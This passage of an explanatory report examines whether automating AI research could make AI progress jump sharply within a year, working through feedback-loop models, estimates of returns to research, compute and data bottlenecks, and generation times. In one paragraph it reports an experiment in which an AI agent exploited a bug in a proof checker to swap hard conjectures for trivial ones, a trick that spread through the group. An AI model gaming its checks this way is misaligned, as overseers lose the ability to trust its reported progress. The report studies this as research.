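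The transition starts and ends surprisingly late in the year-by-year example. If adding 1% more workers to a part of the project finishes that part 1% sooner, the transition begins when AI does 75% of the work and ends when it does 96%. In the table, it starts halfway through the eighth year and lasts about two years, during which the speed-up rises from 3.6 to 15. By Forethought's definition, most of the automation happens before the transition begins.

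Forethought thinks the transition in real AI research could take anything from months to decades. It doesn't expect the transition to be extremely sudden, partly because each feedback loop has a built-in delay, ranging from about three months for training a leading model to years for building a chip factory. Automation also tends to be gradual, especially where tasks are varied, take a long time, or require people to collect data in the physical world. AI software work is narrower than chip work and has left more data online, so Forethought expects the software transition to be the most sudden and chip production the least. It adds that if software improved AI greatly and quickly, the resulting systems could automate chip work suddenly too.

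Needing three months to train each model would do little to prevent a jump within twelve months. Four new models fit into a year, and if each one raises the pace of progress by 41%, the pace quadruples. In the version of the example where the steps keep getting shorter, the last two steps take less than three months each. Stretching them to three months reduces the rise in the last year only from about twelvefold to elevenfold. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take longer than three months, but that developers might avoid the wait by refining the same model repeatedly. They don't know how far such refinement could go.

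### How large is the initial speed-up?

The second quantity, which Forethought calls the initial speed-up, is how much faster AI-driven progress is at first than human-driven progress was just before. For software, Forethought reports estimates from 2 to 20 times and calls them very speculative. Even a 20-fold speed-up is tiny compared with the possible increase in labour, from the few hundred people who worked on software research at the leading laboratories in early 2025 to the equivalent of millions. Progress would speed up by less than labour increases because running experiments and training models would still take time.

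The initial speed-up for chips is even less certain. In interviews cited by Forethought, people thought an AI chip designer that thinks 100 times as fast as human designers might make hardware progress 2 to 4 times as fast. A perfect chip design, reached within two years, might make it 4 to 14 times as fast. Forethought expects the smallest initial speed-up in chip production, where the delays are longest. Companies might also have rapidly increased the number of chips used for AI beforehand by diverting them from other uses, which can't continue once AI uses the whole supply.

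An initial speed-up is a jump only if it comes quickly. A tenfold speed-up spread evenly over ten years is a rise of about 26% a year, whereas the same speed-up within one year is a jump. The initial speed-up also doesn't determine what happens afterwards. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* treats the later returns to research as a separate parameter.

Faster research staff also don't speed up AI progress by the same factor. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published in April 2026 by the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimates that staff who did everything four times as fast would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast. Experiments need chips as well as people, so in this estimate algorithms improve only 2.15 times as fast. About a third of AI progress comes from larger training runs, which faster staff don't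 affect.

Under Redwood Research's formula, the thirtyfold speed-up at the end of the year-by-year example raises AI progress to 4.7 times its original pace, up from 2.4 times a year earlier. The pace roughly doubles in that year, which is less than the several-fold rise that defines a jump. Redwood Research is unsure how much staff matter relative to chips, and the values it finds plausible give a final figure between about 2 and 7.5. This range lies mostly in the lower half of Forethought's range.

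### Why automation arrives in steps

The automated share of research rises unevenly because AI companies improve their systems one model at a time. A company can put a better model to work in research almost as soon as it is finished, and every copy has the new ability, whereas human researchers each have to learn a new skill separately. Until the next model or refinement arrives, the share grows mainly as staff find new uses for the current model.

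Each additional percentage point of automation speeds up research more when the automated share is already high. With s = 30, a model that raises the share from 50% to 60% makes research 23% faster, while one that raises it from 80% to 95% makes research 2.8 times as fast. A company might see most of that later speedup within weeks of switching models.

There are signs of such steps. The amount of code each Anthropic engineer added per day stayed about the same from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed more steeply in 2026, when new models could work alone for longer. At OpenAI, the median researcher's use of AI stayed at roughly $150 to $165 a day into July 2026, then rose to about $600 by late August. The software developer Simon Willison's best guess was that staff had gained access to the model OpenAI later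 released as GPT-6 Astra (Willison, 2026). Both series show AI use rising in steps, but they measure activity rather than the speed of research, so they don't show how much each step sped up research.

Steps also make an acceleration hard to measure. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from a chart that Claude Mythos Preview, which arrived in April 2026, scored about 8 points higher than a model two months older on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests of AI. A rise that size had previously taken about six months. Anthropic itself estimates that progress became 1.9 times as fast if the new trend starts with Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.3 times as fast if it starts one model later, with Opus 4.6.

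## Once AI does the research, would progress keep accelerating?

Full automation would make AI research faster, but progress would keep accelerating afterwards only if the research workforce grew faster than the research got harder. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. But each improvement uses up one of the easier ideas, so the next one takes more work.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this with an imaginary case in which a fixed stock of chips runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down even though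 the workforce keeps growing. If the later doublings take only 3 and 4.5 papers, they last 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress speeds up. The workforce doubles each time, so progress speeds up only if the number of papers needed for each doubling grows by less than a factor of two.

### From human researchers to AI researchers

Economists have a standard equation for this race between effort and difficulty, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe technology in the whole economy. Ord writes it as

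dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

For AI, A is the efficiency of the software, L is the number of researchers, and δ is each researcher's productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, measures how much is lost when researchers working in parallel duplicate work and have to coordinate. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β, which is above 0, measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves.

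Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate = δ · L^λ / A^β

With a fixed number of human researchers, the growth rate falls as A rises. Steady exponential growth therefore needs a growing workforce, with L^λ rising at the same rate as A^β, so A doubles λ/β times each time L doubles. This ratio is r, the returns to research effort. When effort grows exponentially, the total effort so far doubles as often as the workforce does, so r is also the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles.

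Now let AI do all the research. The number of AI researchers is L = C · A, where C is the amount of compute, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many of them on the same chips. Substituting this into the equation gives

growth rate = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

If compute stays fixed, only A can change the growth rate. Doubling A multiplies the speed of research by 2^λ and the difficulty by 2^β. The growth rate therefore rises with every improvement if λ is greater than β (r > 1), stays constant if they are equal (r = 1), and falls if λ is less than β (r < 1).

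Ord also uses the letter r, but for the exponent of A in the equation for dA/dt once AI does the research, which is 1 + λ − β. This exponent and the returns to research effort both equal 1 when λ equals β, but they usually differ otherwise. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, the returns to research effort are 2 and Ord's exponent is 1.5.

Growth has accelerated like this before. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) gives the example of the human population, which took about 1,100 years to double after the year 0. The next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people could farm more land, and they came up with better ways to farm, so output more than doubled each time the population did. The authors expect any acceleration to end eventually, because r must fall below 1 as a technology approaches its physical limits.

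### How quickly would progress accelerate?

If r is above 1, progress accelerates, but the acceleration can be slight or extreme. Suppose compute is fixed, no effort is lost by working in parallel (λ = 1), and the first doubling of software efficiency after full automation takes three months. Each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last, but the workforce is twice as large, so the doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long.

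| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 | r = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling (months) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Second doubling | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Third doubling | 5.4 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Fourth doubling | 7.3 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Fifth doubling | 9.8 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Months until the pace is ten times the original | never | never | 25 | 10 |
| Improvement in software by then | | | 1,000,000-fold | 130-fold |

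At r = 1.9, the pace of progress quadruples in eight months, which is clearly a jump. At r = 1.2, it rises by only about 77% in the first year, then more than quadruples in the second.

A value of r only slightly above 1 could produce a large jump only if software had a great deal of room to improve. At r = 1.2, software has to become a million times as efficient before progress is ten times as fast, and r has to stay at 1.2 throughout. If software ran out of improvements after a thousandfold gain, as in Forethought's "bumpy" scenario, the pace would peak at about three times the original. At r = 1.9, the same gain would allow a 26-fold rise.

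Losses from parallel work also delay the acceleration without changing the threshold. If λ is 0.5 instead of 1, progress reaches the tenfold pace after about 48 months at r = 1.2 and 18 months at r = 1.9.

Even if r is below 1, an initial speed-up can produce a year of fast progress. In one of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes one month. Later doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so progress is slowing, but software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. Forethought roughly estimates that this is similar to the current yearly gain from software, better chips and higher spending combined.

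### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research, because the same ratio applies to progress made by people. They divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Forethought's simplest example covers algorithms in general. The median class of algorithms improved by about 28% a year on problems with large datasets, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7% a year. This gives an r of around 4, though Eth and Davidson advise taking the figure with "an especially large grain of salt".

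They put more weight on Epoch AI's estimates for particular fields:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best mix under fixed limits) | 1.1 |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |

Forethought considers image recognition the most relevant of these fields. The estimate measures effort by the number of researchers, and its 90% range runs from 0.8 to 2.4, so even the preferred figure is compatible with progress that fizzles out. For language models, the technology behind today's leading AI systems, Forethought could cite only a preliminary internal analysis by Epoch AI, which suggested that r was at least as high as in image recognition.

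Eth and Davidson think r could be up to twice as high once they include gains from refining finished models, running them faster and adding software around them. Counting new abilities, and not just doing the same thing with less compute, could plausibly double it again. This gives a range of roughly 1 to 4. But all the historical data comes from years in which compute was growing fast, and researchers may have needed the extra chips to find better algorithms. Eth and Davidson therefore lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed compute.

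With λ = 1, an r of 0.5 means that each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and an r of 2 means that it takes about 30% less time. The range therefore includes both progress that quickly fizzles out and a rapid explosion. The adjustments are mostly judgement, and they are as large as the differences between the fields. In another Forethought estimate, Davidson and Tom Houlden put r at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Davidson and colleagues conclude that r for software is around 1 and possibly slightly higher, so they consider acceleration from software alone about as likely as not.

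### Why the historical data can't settle it

In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill argue that the data and models behind such estimates are less reliable than most people in the debate realise. Their own estimates illustrate the problem. When they measured research effort by the number of published papers, the central estimate of r was above 1 for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models, and highest for language models. A software intelligence explosion looks likely on these figures.

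They then tried a different measure of effort, based on OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. Each year, its spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language models tripled. If compute accounts for two thirds of research effort, these numbers give an r of about 0.96, so the choice of measure alone can move the estimate across the threshold.

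Neither measure counts all the work that went into better language models. Counting papers on language leaves out ideas from other fields, such as the "residual connections" in modern language models, which came from computer vision research. Counting OpenAI's staff and chips leaves out the academic research that OpenAI uses. Research effort in universities has probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise r. For example, if software efficiency triples every year, r is 1 when research effort also triples and about 1.6 when it only doubles.

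The measure of progress is also poor. For language models, Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate over several years, so they had to assume that software improved at a constant pace. This hides any recent change, such as an acceleration when companies began training models to reason at length before answering.

Better records of the past would not solve a deeper problem, which is that algorithms and compute have grown together. An appendix by Cunningham and colleagues uses two formulas for an AI system's capability to show how this can mislead. In the first, capability is the efficiency of the system's algorithms multiplied by its training compute, A × T, so better algorithms improve it even if compute stops growing. In the second, new algorithms help only when there is enough compute to exploit them, so capability is the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T. As long as A and T rise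 in step, the two formulas give identical histories. Once compute is fixed, every new algorithm brings further gains under the first formula but none under the second.

The appendix cites research by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that algorithms for the main stage of training improved about 2.5 times a year for the largest models but only 1.5 times for small ones. This counts against the simple A × T formula. But companies had little reason to look for algorithms that work well on a fixed stock of chips while their own stock was growing so fast. AI researchers with fixed compute might find many such algorithms.

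Ho and Whitfill also doubt that Jones's equation still applies at such speeds. Economists developed it for inputs and outputs that grow by a few percent a year, but an intelligence explosion would multiply the research workforce many times over within a few years. Taken literally, the equation implies that an infinite number of researchers would make infinite progress in five minutes, even though they would still have to wait for experiments to finish. The equation also counts how many AI researchers there are, not how clever they are, and infinitely many copies of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would arguably achieve little. Ord makes a similar point and calls the result a "labour explosion". He treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

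Ho and Whitfill therefore call for experiments. A company could give randomly chosen groups of researchers different amounts of compute and compare how much they improve the software. It could also test whether algorithms discovered in small training runs work in large ones, or hold the algorithm fixed and vary the data to see how much past progress came from better data. Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper versions, such as using AI agents in place of human researchers. An even cheaper option is to ask a company's research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

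Such experiments would address the main weakness of the historical estimates, because they change one input while holding the others fixed. But only a few companies can afford to test ideas in the largest training runs. And an experiment done today measures r for today's software, while the forecast depends on r after AI has made many of the easier discoveries.

### Could progress become infinitely fast?

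In the continuous model, any constant r above 1 makes efficiency reach infinity on a definite date, where the curve has a vertical asymptote. In the example with a three-month first doubling, that date comes after about 27 months at r = 1.2 and 11 months at r = 1.9. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects AI to follow the curve all the way up. The usual view is that something the model leaves out will make progress depart from the curve before then.

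Ord points out that AI improves in steps. Each step lasts one generation time, which is how long it takes for an AI system to help produce a better one. Ord compares this to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. Those steps are so short that a smooth curve describes them well enough, but in AI development a step can take months.

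If each generation of AI takes at least some minimum time to develop, however short, only a limited number of generations can be developed before any given date. Each adds a finite improvement, so the total improvement by that date is finite. A vertical asymptote is possible only if generation times shrink towards zero so quickly that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period.

In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case in which progress would keep accelerating. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run on the faster computers, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would be over within four years. Shrinking doubling times don't always produce this result. If the doublings took one year, then half a year, a third, a quarter and so on, the total time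 would grow without limit, and there would be no date by which infinitely many had happened.

The size of each improvement hardly matters to this result. Adding the same small amount each generation produces a vertical asymptote if generation times shrink fast enough, and no rate of improvement, however large, produces one if they don't.

Forethought had suggested how generation times might shrink. Suppose better algorithms make training 30 times as efficient. A company could then cut a two-month training run to a third of its length and still train a system with ten times as much effective computing power. Repeating this could make training runs shorter and shorter. Ord accepts that AI could shorten the loop substantially but thinks it very unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops can take only seconds, such as an AI agent rewriting the software around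 it, but they affect only a small part of what makes AI better and would soon run out of improvements if nothing else changed.

If each generation improves AI by a constant factor and generation times have a floor, Ord expects four phases:

- People do the research, and AI improves exponentially at human speed.
- AI takes over more of the research and shortens the generation time, so growth is super-exponential.
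- The generation time reaches its floor, and AI improves exponentially at machine speed.
- AI approaches a ceiling, and progress levels off.

The type of chip, the type of algorithm or a lack of training data could stop an intelligence explosion before it reaches the limit of intelligence itself. Different explosions could end at different levels.

### What would a floor mean for a jump?

Progress could still jump without a vertical asymptote. In Ord's account, the pace rises during the super-exponential phase. The floor on generation times determines how far it can rise, and the rate at which those times shrink determines how suddenly it does.

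Suppose each generation doubles the efficiency of AI, the first takes six months, and none can take less than one month. The pace of improvement can then rise sixfold at most. If each generation takes half as long as the last, the pace jumps to that limit in ten and a half months, when efficiency has improved only eightfold. If each is 30% shorter, the pace quadruples in less than eleven months, between the second generation and the sixth. If each is only 10% shorter, the same sixfold speed-up takes more than four years and happens without a jump, since the pace little more than doubles even in the steepest twelve months.

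The improvement per generation could grow as well. If every generation takes three months but the gains are 2-fold, 4-fold, 16-fold and 256-fold, the fourth generation achieves eight doublings in the time the first took to achieve one, so the pace rises eightfold in a year. Ord thinks a constant factor per generation is a more plausible description of the phases, but his argument about asymptotes doesn't depend on the factor being constant.

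Ord's result weakens the case for unlimited growth much more than the case for a jump. He points out that if AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would still bring a decade of progress.

It also makes a jump harder to see coming. Suppose some measure of AI grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. Under the standard model, the measure would appear to be heading for a vertical asymptote. Ord shows that if the pattern continued, growth would be super-exponential but would never become infinite. Past data cannot establish which kind of growth is under way, because a later change in the returns to research or in the generation time can outweigh everything so far. Ord considers returns above the threshold limited evidence for an explosion. He suggests that governments require the leading companies to report their generation times, especially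 for the main stages of training.

### Two models with more than one feedback loop

The basic equation has one feedback loop and assumes AI already does all the research. Two economic models from 2026 relax these assumptions in different ways.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek, 2026) treats technology as a network in which progress in one area speeds up progress in others. According to Cunningham and colleagues, who build on this work, the model puts the links into a table, where each number is how much faster one thing accumulates when there is 1% more of another. Growth accelerates if the table's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the feedback loops, is above 1.

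Two technologies can sustain accelerating progress together even if neither could alone. Suppose software and chip technology each have an r of 0.6, and nothing is lost from parallel work. If only software improves by 1%, the AI workforce grows by 1%, but further software improvements become about 1.7% harder, so progress slows. If both improve by 1%, the workforce grows by 2% while further improvements in each still become only about 1.7% harder, so progress accelerates. In this simple case, the eigenvalue condition reduces to a rule that Davidson and colleagues had used in 2025, that progress accelerates if the r values of the loops add up to more than 1. They put r for chip technology at about 4, so on their numbers the loop through better chips could sustain acceleration even if the software loop could not, though with longer delays.

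In their own model, Cunningham and colleagues separate the efficiency of algorithms from the capability of the AI systems that use them. They ask when AI progress could sustain its own acceleration with no growth in compute or the human workforce. For software, their condition is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

- the return to research, which is the same ratio as r;
- the percentage rise in research effort when AI capability rises by 1%;
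- the percentage rise in AI capability when algorithms become 1% more efficient.

The basic model assumes that the last two multiply to exactly 1, because doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the research workforce. Cunningham and colleagues don't fix their values, so their condition also applies while people still do much of the work. The condition can in principle hold before full automation, and it can fail afterward if more capable AI adds little to research.

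Cunningham and colleagues also make a rough calculation with existing data. They take the return to research as 1, meaning that doubling research inputs doubles algorithmic efficiency, because both have roughly tripled every year. Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Acceleration would therefore sustain itself if research effort doubled with every 4.5-point rise, or grew by about 15% per point. Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive after a 16-point rise, which is one doubling per 8 points, or about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loop is not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration but is probably getting stronger.

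This conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. The paper also cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the return to research rises to about 2.1. Research effort would then need to double only once for every 9.4 points, so the reported gain of one doubling per 8 points would already be enough. Other corrections work in the opposite direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also note that OpenAI's use of research compute for AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months, which means research effort has been growing faster than they assumed and the return to research is lower. The calculation is useful for organising the evidence, but it can't yet establish which side of the threshold AI is on.

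Both models also include economic feedback loops. More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for the chips and data needed to make AI more capable still. These loops can push the combined feedback above the threshold when the software loop falls short, but Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger loops to be slower.

Their paper also shows how an acceleration could be real but limited. The software loop needs AI to be good only at improving algorithms, so AI research could speed up greatly while AI's usefulness in the wider economy grew much more slowly. The acceleration could also be a brief "growth spurt". Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced the compute for that process to zero, training would still use half as much compute as before. Progress would look explosive for a while to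 the team working on the process AI can improve, then stall until AI learned to improve the other one.

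## What could keep the acceleration slow or stop it?

Obstacles to AI progress could delay a jump, make it smaller, spread it over more than a year, or end it after a short spurt. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, lists seven obstacles on the path from human-level AI to systems more capable than large organisations of people, along with something that could counter each one.

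| Friction | How it could slow progress | What could counter it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Companies run out of good new training data | AI-generated data, simulations, methods that learn from less |
| Money and resources | Investment, chips and energy can't grow fast enough | Revenue from AI, greater efficiency, new infrastructure |
| Current methods | Today's kind of neural network never reaches human-level ability | Research into new methods, with AI's help |
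| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort than the last | Cheaper AI researchers that choose better experiments |
| Concepts | Systems trained on human ideas can't form new ones | Large groups of AI systems, or learning directly from the world |
| Evaluation | Nobody can measure superhuman ability quickly and reliably | AI that writes tests and helps human judges |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents, misuse or public anger lead governments to limit AI | Economic and military competition |

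Genewein and colleagues regard the size of each friction as an open research question. Other researchers have tried to answer it for some of the frictions.

### Experiments need compute

A company with a million AI researchers would still have to test their ideas, and those experiments would compete for the same chips the researchers run on. How much this slows progress depends on whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments, for example by designing them better or picking the most promising ones.

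Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, add compute to the standard research equation. They combine it with research labour in this formula:

research effort = (γ · K^ρ + (1 − γ) · L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is the compute available for experiments, L is research labour by people and AI, γ is the weight of compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. If σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ · L^(1−γ).

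The condition for a software explosion depends on σ:

- **If σ is above 1,** labour can replace compute well enough that the usual condition applies, and r, the returns to research effort, must be above 1.
- **If σ is exactly 1,** r must be higher. If compute has a weight of two thirds, for example, r must be above 3.
- **If σ is below 1,** the compute available sets a ceiling on research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Software progress could then run away only if ideas became easier to find as the field advanced. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

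The table uses the formula to show how many times larger research effort becomes as labour grows, with the stock of chips fixed and compute and labour weighted equally.

| Elasticity (σ) | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | 330 | no limit |

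An elasticity below 1 can therefore rule out an explosion and still allow a jump. At an elasticity of 0.8, a thousandfold increase in labour raises research effort more than eightfold, while at 0.5 no increase in labour can more than double it.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that minimises its costs uses more compute per employee. The elasticity σ is the percentage by which that ratio rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. From 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, they estimated σ at 2.58, which implies that compute and labour are easy to substitute for each other.

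They then replaced units of compute with the number of experiments the size of the company's main training run, because realistic experiments may have to grow as the largest models do. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

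The two versions give different results because the price of compute fell while the price of a full-size experiment rose. If chips halve in price but the largest model needs ten times as much compute, a full-size experiment costs five times as much. Companies were spending a growing share of their research budgets on compute. Given the falling price of compute, this suggests that they were using it in place of labour, but given the rising price of experiments, it suggests that they couldn't do without the experiments.

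The data are too weak to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute in most cases, so they took a ratio from a press report, which said OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied it to every company and year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which experiments took 90% of research and development compute and final training runs took 10%.

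Using the wrong ratio would bias the results if the true ratio changed, but not if it stayed constant. The second version is especially vulnerable to this bias, because a fixed ratio implies that every company could always run the same number of full-size experiments. If the first version were correct, adding the size of training runs to the calculation shouldn't have changed the estimate, but the estimate changed drastically. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

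The main reply to the compute argument is that AI could learn more from each experiment. If researchers can predict the behavior of a large model from experiments a thousandth of its size, they can run a thousand times as many. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage like this doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments, or at choosing which ones to run. There are signs that its judgement is improving. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026.

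### How fast is computing capacity growing?

More chips would ease the shortage, but growth in chip sales has slowed. The total computing power of the AI chips sold per quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026). Cunningham and colleagues use an earlier Epoch AI estimate that overall capacity was growing 3.3-fold a year.

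The compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If that continued while a company's total compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, the number of full-size experiments the company could run would fall by 40% to 50% a year. If the company stopped enlarging its AI models, the number would rise 2.5-fold a year. Under the second version of Whitfill and Wu's model, a company might therefore have to choose between larger AI models and faster research.

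A single company can add compute faster than the industry as a whole by buying a larger share of new chips or by diverting chips from serving customers. Genewein and colleagues note that a developer could run about 20 times as many AI researchers within hours by giving them priority over other work. But shifting compute this way yields a one-off gain, as does deciding to stop enlarging models, and neither can sustain an acceleration for long.

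Money may also limit growth. Cunningham and colleagues mention that AI developers could "run out of GDP", meaning the economy grows too slowly to pay for ever larger investments. This would be more likely to stop an acceleration that lasts years than one that is over in twelve months.

### Training runs take months

Some steps have to happen one after another, however many chips a company has. It could run a hundred experiments at once, but if the design of one depends on the result of another, it has to wait for that result. Genewein and colleagues note that AI researchers who think much faster than people would still have to wait for experiments, which tend to get larger. As Ord showed, progress could become infinitely fast only if the generation time shrank rapidly towards zero.

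A company can improve its systems without waiting for a new training run. Genewein and colleagues describe three kinds of recursive self-improvement:

- **Design.** AI writes better code or designs better models and chips.
- **Accumulated knowledge.** AI produces tools, proofs, notes and data that other AI systems can reuse, much as people build on books.
- **Division of labour.** AI systems specialise, and the group uses the resources this saves to grow and specialise further.

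The second and third kinds can start to help within minutes, because an existing model can use a new tool or join a better-organised team straight away. But giving today's models more computing time to think about a problem soon stops improving their results. Groups of AI systems currently gain mostly from working in parallel, so it is unclear how much specialisation would add.

Training runs that take months would therefore limit how sharply progress could accelerate, but a few much better generations of models within one year would still be a jump.

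### Progress may stall where answers are hard to check

AI improves fastest at tasks where a computer can check its work. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains how this works in mathematics. AI generates many problems and solutions, a program keeps the correct solutions, and developers train the next model on them. The program AlphaZero learned chess in four hours by playing against itself. No comparable automatic check exists for whether a research direction is promising or a business plan is wise.

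The podcaster Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, replies that AI research has many measurable targets. Developers can test how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or how many open mathematical problems it solves. He also argues that improvements spread from one kind of task to another. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, to improve translation, and it later proved good at generating text and images. Patel expects AI that is unusually good at AI research to compress the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 into one year.

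One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that most of the work is choosing a target and preventing AI from gaming it. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment that supports her concern. A group of AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures at a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents tried to warn the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating. If something similar happened in AI research, measured progress could rise rapidly even though real progress had stalled.

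One of Patel's harder tests is how quickly an AI that has seen only texts written before 1700 could work out general relativity. Genewein and colleagues consider a nearly identical case, a modern model trained only on science from before Newton. They think it "highly improbable" that the model could do so, because it would lack calculus and the concept of universal gravitation. They call this the abstraction barrier. Even if it is real, millions of AI systems with ordinary human concepts could greatly speed up research, so the barrier would probably limit how far an explosion goes more than whether a jump occurs.

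The disagreement extends to whether AI would have enough data. Davidson told Transformer that AI could probably learn most skills from digital environments once it learned as efficiently as people do. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, a tiny fraction of what Waymo needed to train its self-driving cars, so it is clearly possible to learn much more efficiently than those cars did. Tom Reed, formerly of the research group GovAI, thinks that some of the necessary data doesn't exist yet. He expects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work aloud, collecting enough data would take months and the first attempt would fail. He expects such delays to stretch a takeoff over several more years.

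Patel offers some evidence that AI could produce better data without outside experts. He and a student at Princeton compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better designs did. The data improved mainly because AI researchers found better ways to filter it and to generate artificial data. AI might automate this kind of work early. But the study covers only the first stage of training, and companies that build practice environments for later stages still depend on scarce experts. One such company, Trajectory Labs, told Transformer that only so many people in the world are skilled at attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses.

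How much this slows the acceleration depends on how much of AI research is hard to check. If people had to keep doing a tenth of the work because it was hard to check, Amdahl's law would cap the speed-up of research at ten times, which leaves room for a jump. If AI couldn't learn to judge research directions and people had to approve every important step, the limit could be much lower. The acceleration might also be confined to easily tested abilities, such as programming and mathematics, making it real but narrower than the scores suggest.

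### Chips, factories and physical experiments are slow

Manufacturing and shipping delays could keep the acceleration slow. *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (geohot, 2026), a blog post by someone whose company sells a device about as complex as a mobile phone, says that making a chip takes about three months. It also describes suppliers sending the wrong parts and components failing after 20 minutes. Shipping from China takes three weeks unless the customer pays for air freight, and the post argues that AI won't make the boat move faster.

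Genewein and colleagues make the same point about science. AI might propose a new physical law in seconds, but chemical reactions would not run any faster, and no computer can simulate a new organism or the weather precisely over long periods. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agrees that some delays would remain even with very advanced AI. An example in Transformer is medicines that slow ageing, which might take 60 years to test.

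These delays would hardly slow software research, which needs no new factories. They would affect a software-led jump mainly by keeping the supply of chips from growing much faster than planned. During a twelve-month jump, a company would have to rely largely on chips it already owned or that were already in production. If researchers then ran out of ways to improve the software, progress would slow until more hardware became available. The delays are therefore more likely to end a jump early, or to postpone its effects on the physical world, than to prevent it from starting.

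Slow data transfer between chips can also limit how well a company uses its hardware. Models run on thousands of chips at once, and as the models grow, moving data between chips can take longer than the calculations. Genewein and colleagues expect diminishing returns from adding more chips unless engineers find better ways to connect them.

### Organisations change slowly

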